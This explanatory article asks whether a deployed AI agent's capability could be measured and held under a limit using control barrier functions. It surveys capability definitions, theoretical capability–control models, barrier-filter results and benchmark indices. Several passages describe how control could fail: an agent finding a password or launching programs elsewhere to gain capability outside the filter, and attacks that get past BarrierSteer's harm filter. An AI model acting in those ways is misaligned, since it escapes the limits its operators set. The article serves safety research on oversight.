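# Can an AI system's capability be tracked as a single quantity during deployment?

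## What a limit on capability would have to measure

In AI safety, a capability limit is a rule that keeps an AI system's abilities below a chosen level. The limits that AI companies discussed in late 2026 concern development. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes one suggestion from OpenAI, under which each developer would commit not to cross a common limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached some milestone. A runtime limit would act later and faster, holding a deployed system below the chosen level while it works, much as flight-control software stops a pilot from pulling an aircraft into a stall. The software can do this because it reads measurements such as airspeed many times a second and can move the control surfaces that change them. It is an open question whether any measurement of an AI system could serve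 the same purpose as airspeed.

Suppose an operator runs a research agent, which is a language model inside a software loop that lets it plan, act and look at the results. The model's weights, the numbers that training produced, don't change throughout. On Monday the agent can only read and write text. On Tuesday the operator connects a code interpreter, so the agent can run and test the programs it writes. On Wednesday the operator adds web access. On Thursday the operator allows ten times as much computing time per task, which the agent can use for longer reasoning or more attempts.

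Thursday's agent can get more done than Monday's, though how much more will vary by task. The parameter count, the computation used in training and the test score the developer published at release did not change. The number of connected tools went from zero to one to two, then stayed the same on Thursday, when only the computing allowance changed. These numbers are all easy to look up, but none of them tracks how the agent's capability changed over the week.

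### Capability and its neighbours

Capability here means what a system can achieve when it is trying and someone has prompted and equipped it well. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, define it in nearly the same way, as the behaviours a system can perform under ideal conditions, with enough resources and the best available elicitation (the work of getting a system to show what it can do). They add that this may be very different from what the system manages in realistic conditions.

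Propensity, as distinct from capability, is what a system tends to do in deployment, under the prompts and safety mechanisms in force there. A chatbot that could write malware but always refuses has the capability but not the propensity.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) expresses the difference in formulas, starting from a standard model in psychometrics. In this model, the probability that a system succeeds at a task is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's capability, b is the task's difficulty, a sets how steeply the probability rises with capability, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Higher capability always makes success more likely. When θ equals b, the system succeeds half the time. With a = 1, it succeeds about 88% of the time when θ is two units above b, and about 12% when θ is two units below.

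More capability improves performance, but more of a propensity can make it worse. One of their examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The $30 gamble has the highest average payoff ($15, against $10 and $5), so a system that is too reckless or too timid chooses wrong. Success peaks within a band of risk aversion, which they model by multiplying a rising curve by a falling one. A ceiling therefore makes sense for capability, but for risk aversion it isn't clear whether the limit should be a maximum or a minimum.

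Safety is another reason to target capability. An operator who knows that a system cannot do a certain kind of damage does not need to know whether it is inclined to. The definition of capability therefore has to cover what a system can do when it tries, because a limit based on what it usually does would stop working as soon as its behaviour changed.

Performance on one occasion differs from both capability and propensity. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) borrows the distinction between competence and performance, under which a system can fail at a task it is able to do, for example because the prompt was poor or a tool timed out. Capability is a latent quantity that an evaluator has to infer from a pattern of successes and failures. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) recommends making that inference instead of stopping at raw test scores, but acknowledges that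 it is harder, because the evaluator needs a good account of how ability and task difficulty together produce the results. A runtime limiter would have to make the same inference from whatever the agent happens to be doing at the time, and easy work gives very little evidence about what the agent could do with hard work.

Risk is different again because it depends on what surrounds the system. Stix and colleagues compare two AI systems in a military environment, one that transliterates archival documents and one in active use for targeting. A malfunction in the targeting system would matter far more. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a narrow ability can have large consequences when it works through a powerful interface, while a system that excels at mathematics may have little influence beyond the setting where people use it. A limit on capability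 is therefore at best an indirect limit on risk, and the right level for it would differ between deployments.

### The model and the system

The model is the trained network. The system is the model plus its scaffold (the software loop around it), memory, computing power and access (the tools, permissions, data and connections that a deployment gives the system). For Sienicki and Sienicki, the right thing to assess is often the complete deployed system, and *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes deployment as the point where a capable model becomes a system whose actions have consequences, because the model now has real sessions and permissions to act with.

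Papers differ considerably in how they use the word "capability". *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a governance framework for AI agents, uses "capabilities" for the actions a system can carry out with its tools, such as running code or searching the internet. Under the definitions above, having a search tool is a matter of access, while capability is what the agent can find out with it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also distinguishes what an agent can technically do from what it has the authority to do. For example, a research agent may be able to write a valid order to a stockbroker even though the rules of its deployment forbid placing it. This distinction matters for a limiter because an operator can withdraw authority instantly but has no comparable way to withdraw skill.

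We can write the research agent's capability at any point in the week as C = F(w, s, m, a, c), where w stands for the weights, s for the scaffold, m for memory, a for access and c for computing power. The weights do not change in ordinary deployment, so any number that depends on w alone is the same on Thursday as on Monday. A limiter that uses such a number will either block the agent from the start or never block it. A useful runtime limit therefore has to measure the whole system.

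One could instead rate the model by its worst case, the most it could do with any tools and computing power that someone might plausibly give it. That rating would be sensible for deciding whether to release the model, but it would stay constant during deployment, so it would be the same for Monday's text-only agent as for Thursday's more dangerous one. If a system kept training while it worked, the rating could change with its weights, but it would still miss changes in the system's tools and memory.

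In the example, the operator made every change deliberately and could have written each one down. But an agent can also change what it is able to do by saving notes that improve its next attempt, writing a helper program, or finding a password in a file. *ACaM* (2026), a method for mapping what an agent can do before deployment, starts from the problem that nobody knows the full set of actions in advance, because the language model picks which tools to call and its choices can vary between runs. Checking the tools one at a time misses what they allow in combination, so ACaM maps the agent as a whole.

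### Capability as a curve in theoretical work

Theoretical papers mostly skip these difficulties by writing capability as one variable, often a function of time, C(t), and comparing it with some measure of safety or control. It is reasonable to worry about the gap between the two. As *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says, supervising a system that is more capable than its overseer is difficult, and gets harder as the difference widens.

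*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) represents capability as a variable C with no time index. The potential damage D(C) grows with C, and the probability of catastrophe that society will accept is proportional to D(C)^(−α), with α at least 1. If α is 1 and the potential damage grows tenfold, the acceptable probability falls to a tenth. Yao concludes that the permissible alignment error, the share of situations in which the system may act unsafely, goes to zero as C goes to infinity. The proof requires the potential damage to grow without bound, and it gives no way to determine the value of C for an actual system.

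Expressiveness, the number of inputs on which an architecture can produce any pattern of yes-or-no answers, is the closest Yao comes to something measurable. Yao assumes that expressiveness rises with capability, and offers limiting it as one of three ways forward, alongside accepting the risk and finding new approaches to safety. But expressiveness is a property of the architecture, so a designer could cap it before training, after which it would be another constant.

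Sienicki and Sienicki write the comparison as a subtraction, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), where C_control(t) is the combined capacity of developers, institutions and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor and interrupt AI behaviour. They call this "conceptual notation" and do not use it as a measurement, because no one has calibrated a common scale for the two terms, and rescaling two unrelated indices to run from 0 to 1 would not make them comparable.

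Sienicki and Sienicki are right to insist on a common scale for capability and control, because otherwise the gap between them depends on the choice of units. For example, if capability goes from 40 to 60 on one scale while control goes from 50 to 60 on another, the gap (capability minus control) moves from −10 to 0, and control appears to have just about kept up. If control is instead reported on a scale half as long, the same progress runs from 25 to 30. The gap then moves from 15 to 30, and control appears to have been behind from the start. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that an aggregate score can improve while protection in one critical channel remains inadequate, which would be true even with a common scale.

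Other models also specify how capability changes over time. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which studies how long agreements to restrain AI development could last, frontier capability F(t) runs from 0 to 1, the point where AI surpasses human scientific ability in every domain. It grows at the rate φ(F)·(xK)^ε, where K is the world's stock of computing power, x is the share used for capability research, ε sets how strongly research responds to extra computing, and φ(F) increases with capability because more capable models speed up the research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) adds a stock of safety knowledge S(t) and a hazard rate that is never less than h(F)·e^(−S), where h(F) is the hazard rate at capability F with no safety knowledge. Development has to keep the hazard rate under a fixed ceiling. If h(1) were a hundred times the ceiling, S would have to reach at least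 ln 100, or about 4.6, by the time F reached 1.

This is the closest that theory comes to a limiter, with a capability variable, a safety variable and a threshold that a function of the two, F, must not cross. But F is stipulated, and no instrument measures it. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), which models a similar race between capability A and oversight S, acknowledges that treating the ratio S/A as a measure of adequate oversight is a modelling assumption. The time scale is also wrong for a runtime limit. In these development models, t is measured in months and capability rises because laboratories do more research, whereas the research agent's capability rises within hours or seconds when someone connects something to it. An argument about the capability curve for the whole field therefore does not automatically apply to a single deployment.

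### Five requirements

To slow AI development, Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would restrict the computing power that companies spend on improving capabilities. They require that cutting the restricted quantity slows progress, even when companies relabel their work to escape the definition, and that experts mostly agree on how to classify a given activity. They note that counting everything an AI company does would meet all of these requirements. The runtime equivalent is a limiter that permits nothing, so any list of requirements has to assume that the system is still meant to do useful work.

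For a number that limits a running system, the requirements are these:

1. The number rises whenever a relevant danger rises. Pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, fails this: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.
2. The number covers every relevant danger. A tally based on the descriptions of an agent's tools would miss a dangerous ability that, as *ACaM* warns can happen, no tool's description declares.
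3. The operator can read the number during operation, with a known error. A test suite that takes a day to run gives Tuesday's figure for Wednesday's agent.
4. The operator can act on the number. A score that has just gone over the limit is little use if nobody can tell which tool to disconnect to bring it back down.
5. The operator knows the fastest rate at which the number can rise. A limiter that checks once a minute will miss an agent that finds an administrator's password and uses it within ten seconds.

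A number can rise with every danger it covers and still leave others out. A score that measures hacking ability well might be useless for biology. It is hard to check whether a number covers everything it should because, as Stix and colleagues found for loss-of-control risks, researchers don't agree on which capabilities matter, at what thresholds they become critical, or how several moderate ones add up. The lack of agreed thresholds also makes it hard to act on the number, since the operator has to set the limit somewhere.

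The measure also has to stay faithful to capability when people want to keep the number within the limit. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) object that a developer could game a limit on pretraining loss, for instance by building a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Even evaluators with time and dedicated test suites already struggle to measure capability. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at the evaluation organisation METR report that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

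The rate at which capability rises is easy to overlook because AI progress has looked fairly smooth over years of development. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* relies on that smoothness. But even a smooth curve can steepen. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, capability takes about 15 months to cover the first half of its scale and about 3 to cover the second, so a checking schedule that suited the first half would be, on average, about five times too slow for the second. Within a deployment, capability can't be relied on to rise smoothly. The research agent gained web access between Tuesday night and Wednesday morning. Sienicki and Sienicki call the general problem control lag, which occurs when consequential changes to a system arrive faster than people can assess and respond to them. Control engineers face the same problem with machines, and one of their standard tools for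 keeping a machine within safe bounds, the barrier function, restricts how fast a quantity may approach its limit.

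## How a barrier function keeps a quantity within bounds

Suppose a small robot is driving towards a wall. It obeys velocity commands instantly, so a controller only needs to know its distance from the wall, p. In control engineering, p is the robot's state, the information about the present that is enough to work out what happens next. The input is whatever the controller can choose, here the velocity u, which is negative when the robot moves towards the wall. The dynamics are the rule by which the state and input determine how the state changes. For this robot, p changes at the rate u. The safe set contains every acceptable state, which here means p ≥ 0.

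Control engineers usually define safety as forward invariance, which means that a system that starts in the safe set stays there. Checking this directly would require reasoning about every possible future. A control barrier function replaces that with a check on the present moment. It is a function h of the state that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it, and the controller has to keep h from falling too quickly. For the robot, h can be p.

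### The barrier condition

More generally, engineers write the dynamics as ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u. Here x is the state, ẋ is its rate of change, f(x) is the drift (how the state moves when the input is zero) and g(x) is the effect of the input. A smooth function h is a control barrier function if, at every state where the engineer claims safety,

sup over u in U of ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The gradient ∇h(x) measures how h responds to small changes in the state, so the left side is a rate of change of h. U is the set of inputs the machine can produce, and "sup" (supremum) means taking the input that makes h rise fastest or fall slowest. On the right, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, often a positive constant times h. So h may fall at a rate of up to α(h), which is large deep inside the safe set and shrinks to zero at the edge.

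Suppose α(h) = 0.5h, with distance in metres and time in seconds. The robot may approach the wall at up to 2 metres per second when it is four metres away, but at only 0.5 metres per second when it is one metre away. If it starts four metres away and always approaches as fast as the rule allows, its distance after t seconds is 4e^(−0.5t) metres, which never reaches zero.

*Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (Kim, 2026) restates the standard theorem. If h satisfies the condition and its gradient is not zero at the edge of the safe set, then any controller makes the safe set forward invariant as long as it always picks an input satisfying the inequality and its output varies reasonably smoothly with the state.

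Software acts in steps, so a capability limiter would more naturally use the discrete version. Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, require h to be negative at every unsafe state. They also require that, whenever h is not negative, some input achieves

h(next) ≥ (1 − α)·h(now).

In this version, α is the largest fraction of the remaining margin that one step may use up, and it must be greater than 0 and at most 1. At α = 0.1, a margin of 50 may shrink to 45 in one step and to 40.5 in the next. At α = 1, one step may use up the whole margin, so the next state only has to be safe.

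### The safety filter

Any controller that satisfies the inequality will do, so engineers often leave the existing controller alone and put a safety filter after it. The filter repeats the same steps many times a second:

1. It reads the state. Say the robot is 4 metres from the wall.
2. It receives the input that the main controller proposes, for example 3 metres per second towards the wall (u = −3).
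3. It works out which inputs satisfy the barrier condition. With α(h) = 0.5h, these are all values of u from −2 upwards.
4. It applies the permitted input closest to the proposal, which is −2. A proposal of −1 would have passed through unchanged.

For a machine with several inputs, the last step becomes a quadratic program, a standard optimisation problem that here minimises ‖u − u_proposed‖² over the inputs that satisfy the inequality. Because the inequality is linear in u, a computer can solve this fast enough to control the machine as it moves.

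The main controller can be a person, a conventional program or a neural network that nobody understands, and this flexibility is much of the appeal for AI safety. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, a filter lets the learner explore while blocking actions that would break the barrier condition. Other safe-learning methods limit total violations over time, or subtract points for each one. Kim calls penalty-based systems "safety-informed" at best, because a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty.

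For a complicated system, nobody may be able to write down h by hand. Tan and colleagues show that reinforcement learning can supply one. They give the learner a reward of 1 for each step that avoids failure and 0 for a step into failure, which ends the episode. Each step into the future multiplies a reward's weight by a factor γ. The value of a state is the total discounted reward that the best policy could collect from there. With γ = 0.99, a state from which the system can stay safe forever is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 100. A state from which failure is unavoidable within ten steps is worth at most (1 − 0.99¹⁰)/(1 − 0.99), or about 9.6. If unavoidable failure always comes within ten steps, subtracting a threshold of 50 from the value gives a valid barrier function, positive for states from which the system can stay safe and negative for those from which it can't.

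That proof uses the true value function, which a trained network only approximates. The result still holds if the approximation error is small enough at every state, but average performance is a poor guide to whether it is. Tan and colleagues trained networks to balance a pole on a moving cart and then checked the barrier conditions at sampled states. A plain network had an average return of 493 and met the conditions at about 48% of the states. A network whose output they confined to the possible range of values had a similar average return, 500, but met the conditions at about 75%. The second network's barrier also classified less of the sampled space as safe, 48% compared with 77%.

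### A fighter jet at the edge of its envelope

In September 2024, a pilot flying from Edwards Air Force Base in California repeatedly tried to push a modified F-16 past limits that a filter enforced. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report the tests in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*. As far as they know, this was the first time a control strategy based on barrier functions was used on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft.

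The set of all states within the limits is often too large to use as the safe set. For example, a jet in a steep dive may still be just above an altitude floor when no control input can keep it from going below. The filter, called Guardrails, therefore uses a smaller set, containing only states from which a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, would bring the aircraft to safety without breaking any limit. The software simulates this manoeuvre from the current state and computes the barrier function's value, h, from the closest the simulated flight comes to a limit.

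Guardrails also does not use the quadratic program. Its controller sends the aircraft (1 − λ) times the pilot's command plus λ times the backup command, where λ = e^(−β·max(0, h)) and β is a positive constant. Far from any limit, λ is close to zero and the pilot flies normally. At the edge, where h = 0, λ is 1 and the backup manoeuvre takes over.

The aircraft completed all fourteen test scenarios over five flights. It stayed within its altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to break through each, and it turned away from a virtual fence despite aggressive commands to roll towards it. However, measured g-force went past its limits of 0.2 and 4 g by fractions of a g.

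The team limited g-force only by capping the command sent to the aircraft. In their simplified model, the actual g-force follows the command without overshooting, so capping the command also caps the g-force. The real actuators are more complicated, which led to small overshoots. An extra margin would probably have prevented them, but they happened in a very well-understood machine with sensors that measured g-force directly. The filter also activated further from the floor than it needed to, and the jet bobbed up and down while the pilot pushed against the filter.

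An AI operator would need an equivalent of the level turn, a fallback that reliably returns the system to a safe condition. Disconnecting every tool is the natural candidate, though it works less well if the agent has already copied a password or started a program on another machine.

### A capability limit of 100

Suppose the research agent had an agreed capability score C, and the operator set the limit at 100. The state is C, the input is the decision to grant or refuse each tool the agent asks for, and h = 100 − C. If C is now 80, h is 20. With α = 0.2, the next h must be at least 0.8 × 20 = 16, so C may rise to at most 84. The filter must therefore refuse a tool that would add 10 points, even though C would reach only 90.

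Waiting to add a 10-point tool doesn't help, because each smaller upgrade reduces the next permitted rise. If smaller upgrades take C to 84, the next permitted rise is 3.2 points and the one after that is 2.56. A 10-point tool needs a margin of at least 50, so the agent could only have received it while C was 50 or lower. Unlike the robot, which can slow down as it nears its wall, an agent usually gains a tool's full capability in one step.

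The operator could raise α instead. At α = 0.5 the 10-point tool is just allowed, and at α = 1 any tool that leaves C at 100 or below is allowed. If the operator knows C and the effect of each tool exactly, and C changes only when the operator approves it, then α = 1 is as safe as α = 0.2. In that case the barrier function adds nothing to the rule "refuse whatever would take C past 100". A smaller α is worth the extra refusals when the operator lacks some of that knowledge.

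If the operator knows C only to within 6 points, a reading of 80 could mean a true value of 86, so the worst-case h is 14 and the permitted rise is 0.2 × 14 = 2.8 points. Once the reading reaches 94, the true value may already be 100, and the filter has to block every upgrade. With an error of 20 points, it would have to block every upgrade at the current reading of 80.

If the agent can acquire a tool outside the filter, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose it finds a password that adds 25 points to C. C rises from 80 to 105 without any request that the filter could have refused. The operator could allow for one such jump by keeping C at 75 or below, but that requires knowing how large the jump could be, and gains from tools can be sudden.

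### What the theorem assumes

The guarantee depends on four conditions. The engineer must know the dynamics and measure the state. The controller must be able to stop h from falling too fast, and h must satisfy the barrier condition throughout the region where the engineer claims safety. In *Dynamic Safety Under Uncertainty*, a doctoral thesis on barrier functions, Cosner (2025) says that the usual assumptions rarely hold in the real world and that relying on them can lead to false confidence and catastrophic failures.

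In a March 2026 critique, Kim argues that presentations of the method often skip the verification step. The result is a tautology, in which someone assumes that a controller exists that keeps the system safe and concludes that the system is safe. Kim distinguishes a candidate barrier function, which is any smooth function whose non-negative region contains only acceptable states, from a valid one, which satisfies the inequality under the machine's true input limits. Most of the work is in showing that a candidate is valid, since writing one down is easy.

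If the robot has mass, the controller chooses its acceleration instead of its velocity. The state then includes velocity v as well as distance p, and the controller can no longer maintain p ≥ 0 from every state that satisfies it. Kim illustrates this with a deliberately absurd example in which the robot is at the wall and moving towards it at the speed of light. With a maximum braking rate of u_max, a robot approaching the wall can stop in time only if p ≥ v²/(2u_max). At 10 metres per second and a maximum braking rate of 5 metres per second squared, it needs 10 metres, so a robot 9 metres away will hit the wall even if it brakes as hard as it can.

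The condition C ≤ 100 might define the same kind of set as p ≥ 0. If an agent at C = 95 is halfway through writing a program to extend its own abilities, the operator could already be too late to keep C within the limit. A valid h would have to account for such gains in progress and the time needed to stop them. Calculating how far C would rise before it stopped requires a model of how the agent's capability grows.

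Kim also objects that many demonstrations use passively safe systems, which stay in the safe set if the controller does nothing. The robot that takes velocity commands is one example, because it can simply stop. A plain geometric constraint would also keep it out of the wall, so its success is weak evidence for claims about machines with momentum. A long run of successes is also weak evidence, because a system can fail after a million successful trials.

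The agent in the worked example is also passively safe as long as C changes only when the operator approves a request, which is why the plain cap worked just as well. Once the agent can improve without asking, C has drift, and the operator needs an input that lowers C. Refusing requests is not enough, and withdrawing access doesn't remove the agent's skill.

Choosing α well cannot make up for a lack of control authority. According to Kim, a large α lets the system approach the edge quickly and may then require more braking than the machine can provide. A small α is easier to satisfy but makes the system overcautious. For a limiter, the operator would have to choose α based on the fastest rate at which C can rise, which nobody has measured for a deployed agent.

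### Noisy measurements

A controller that has only an estimate of the state must still satisfy the barrier condition for the true state. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) addresses this problem. One approach is to use measurement-robust barrier functions, introduced in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020), which assume a known bound on the estimation error and tighten the barrier condition to account for it.

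van Dolderen (2025), in *Confidence-Adaptive Lipschitz-Managed Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control*, gives the tightened condition in a convenient form. The filter evaluates the usual inequality at the estimated state but subtracts a buffer, a + b‖u‖, from the left side. Both a and b are proportional to the largest possible estimation error. They also grow with the sensitivity of the terms in the inequality to changes in the state. If the estimate passes this stricter test, every true state within the error bound passes the original one. The step from a permitted rise of 4 to one of 2.8 in the capability example works in much the same way.

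Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, tested the idea on a Segway that estimated its state with an onboard stereo camera. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) handles limited inputs and estimation error together. Its method shrinks the safe set so that whenever the estimate lies in the smaller set, the true state lies in the original set and a safe input exists.

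A worst-case buffer can block safe actions. In van Dolderen's example, a robot has to pass between two obstacles, but the allowance for error enlarges them on the map until the gap closes, so the robot stops even though a safe path exists. Van Dolderen lets the buffer vary with how well the robot can see, and in tight places ignores the most extreme sensitivity values while also capping the speed. In simulation, this made the filter up to 68.5% less conservative without collisions, but the worst-case proof only holds when none of those values are ignored. An operator of a capability limiter would be similarly tempted to relax the margin if the agent stopped making progress.

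*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) removes the need to know the error bound in advance. It adds a term such as γ₁y + γ₂y² to the right side of the inequality, where y measures how strongly the input affects h. Small errors then leave the original safe set intact, and larger ones let the state leave it by a limited amount. With γ₁ = γ₂ = 1 and α(h) = 0.2h, an input error of up to 1 keeps the state within the safe set, while an error of 3 lets h fall as low as −5, which would correspond to C = 105 in the capability example. The size of the error must still be known to determine which guarantee applies. The paper also assumes unlimited inputs when it guarantees that a function satisfying the new inequality exists whenever an ordinary barrier function does.

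*Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (Kolathaya and Ames, 2018) had earlier shown that a filter without such a term can fail badly. In its example, the state x must stay at or below 2, and a controller that does nothing keeps it there when there is no disturbance. Under a constant disturbance of 1, x rises from 2 without limit. Adding a suitable correction to the controller keeps x at or below 2.25 under the same disturbance.

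### Random disturbances

All these results assume errors of bounded size. Random noise is harder to handle, because an unlikely run of shocks can exceed any fixed margin. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Clark, 2020) appeared to offer an ideal solution, a version of the barrier condition that guaranteed safety with probability 1 for all time. Roughly, the condition required the average rate of change of h to be at least −h.

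*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) disproved that theorem with a very short counterexample. Clark had published the original result, and several other papers had relied on it by then. The counterexample is a quantity that wanders at random with no tendency to rise or fall, and that counts as safe while it is at least zero. If h is the quantity itself, its average rate of change is 0, which is never less than −h in the safe region, so the condition holds everywhere there. But the quantity will sooner or later wander below zero, and no controller acts to stop it.

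The corrected condition subtracts the variance of the noise divided by h. This term grows without limit as h approaches zero, so if the noise persists at the edge, the controller has to push back with unlimited force. The force also has to grow fast enough, because if it grows only like 1/√h against steady noise, there is still some chance of crossing.

An operator has only limited power to reduce an agent's capability. Where C fluctuates randomly, a realistic limiter can therefore at best guarantee that the probability of crossing the limit within a stated period is small. Cosner's thesis develops such guarantees for robots. The guarantees depend on a good model of the noise, which for capability would mean knowing how often an agent happens to find something useful and how much capability it gains as a result.

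### Barrier functions inside language models

Researchers have begun to apply barrier functions to language models, with a score for harmful text in place of distance or altitude. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents BarrierSteer, a method that applies barrier functions to a hidden state, the long list of numbers that one layer of the network produces at each token (a word or piece of a word). The barrier functions are small neural networks. Tran and colleagues train them so that all of them give positive values for hidden states from safe responses, and at least one gives a negative value for hidden states from harmful responses. The labels apply to whole responses, so every token of a harmful response counts as harmful.

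As the model generates text, BarrierSteer treats the change in hidden state from one token to the next as the input. If that change would violate the barrier condition, BarrierSteer replaces it with the nearest change that satisfies the condition. If there are several barriers, it combines them into one smooth function that is positive only if every barrier is positive.

Tran and colleagues tested four open models from 2023 and 2024, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The table compares each model without and with the filter, in per cent. Standard attacks are nine known methods for getting harmful answers out of a model, which also supplied training data for the barriers. Adaptive attacks are optimised against the defended model and were not used in training. GSM8K is a test of school mathematics.

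| Model | Standard attacks that succeed | Adaptive attacks that succeed | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70 → 53 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74 → 19.6 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72 → 1.6 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62 → 24.8 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

The filter stops nearly all standard attacks and takes only about 2.4 milliseconds per steered token on the smallest model. Adaptive attacks still succeed more than half the time against Gemma, though results vary widely between runs. Most of the results fit Tran and colleagues' description of the models' usefulness as preserved, but Qwen's mathematics score fell by almost half. Stronger steering reduced usefulness much more. At the highest setting on Qwen, standard attacks never succeeded, but the model refused 77% of harmless test prompts that resembled harmful ones, up from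 about 28%, and its score on a general knowledge test dropped from 56% to 38%.

BarrierSteer's formal guarantee covers hidden states and holds only if the learned barriers capture what people mean by harm. BarrierSteer also models the hidden state as something it can move directly, with no drift, like the robot that takes velocity commands, so staying on the right side of a boundary is easy in that model. It is harder to know whether the boundary is in the right place and whether a hidden state on the safe side leads to safe text. The evidence on both questions is in the table.

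Another weakness of an ordinary barrier function is that it lets a system sit right next to the limit, where a small error can push it over. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, October 2026) addresses this with a barrier Lyapunov function, a penalty that becomes infinite at a chosen margin ε, before the system reaches the limit. One version is V(h) = log(h/(h − ε)). With ε = 0.1, the penalty is about 0.4 at h = 0.3 and 2.4 at h = 0.11. When the penalty is above a target level, the filter makes it decay, which drives h back up to a chosen clearance.

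Here the state is the set of token representations in an idealised transformer (the network design behind most language models), with depth in the network treated as time. The filter adjusts the first token to bound a toxicity score computed from the last token. Singh and colleagues simulated a transformer with two tokens, each a point on a circle, and set h to 0.5 minus the toxicity score.

Across 150 undisturbed runs, the median closest approach to the limit was 0.34 with the new filter and 0.08 with an ordinary barrier filter. The score never crossed the limit with either filter, but 1.3% of the new filter's runs broke the 0.1 margin that the theorem protects. Singh and colleagues think a plausible cause is that the proof assumes continuous correction, while the simulation corrected in steps. The new filter also used about 56 times as much control effort. Under an adversarial disturbance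 of size 0.1, the score crossed the toxicity limit in 18% of runs with the new filter and 55% with the ordinary one. At size 0.2, the figures were 65% and 78%. Singh and colleagues make no claim about deployed language models.

Neither filter limits capability. The research agent could gain web access and ten times the computing time without changing its harm score, as long as its text still looked harmless. A harm classifier can learn from labelled responses because people can judge a response's harm by reading it, but they can't tell from the response what the system could have done on a harder task with better tools. A barrier on capability would therefore need another source for C, and the most developed candidates start from benchmark scores.

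## Capability indices built from benchmark scores and task length

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmark scores are the easiest capability numbers to obtain, but each benchmark only separates models within a limited range of capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much better. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense.

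Scores can't be compared directly across benchmarks, since scoring 60% on an easy test may take less ability than scoring 20% on a hard one. Examiners have the same problem with exams of different difficulty, and they usually address it with item response theory.

### Item response theory

The psychometric formula given with the definition of capability, σ(a(θ − b)), comes from item response theory. In an exam, θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the difficulty of one question, or item.

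Statisticians can't observe ability (θ) or difficulty (b) directly, so they estimate the values that make the observed right and wrong answers most likely. Inverting the formula gives a(θ − b) = ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the model's probability of success. This quantity is 0 when p is 50%, about 1 when p is 73% and about −1 when p is 27%.

Suppose every slope a is 1. Models A and B take an easy test, on which A scores 73% and B scores 50%, so A is one unit more capable than B. Models B and C take a hard test, on which B scores 27% and C scores 50%, so C is also one unit more capable than B. A and C are therefore equally capable, although they never took the same test. B's two results also show that the hard test is one unit harder than the easy one. If no model had taken both tests, there would be no way to compare A with C.

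With real results from more models and tests, different chains of comparison from A to C give slightly different answers, so the statistician looks for the values that minimize the overall error.

### How Epoch builds its index

The research organisation Epoch AI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from 41 of them into one score for each model. Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch and Google DeepMind, set out the underlying method, which rests on one equation:

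score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. A benchmark whose problems are about equally hard has a steep slope, because a small gain in capability is enough for a model to start solving most of them. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems has a shallow slope.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A complete table would hold 6,802, so about four-fifths of it was empty. Models tested on several benchmarks linked those benchmarks, as model B does in the example, and Ho and colleagues dropped any model with three results or fewer. Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. In a few seconds, it adjusts all of them together to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty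 for extreme values.

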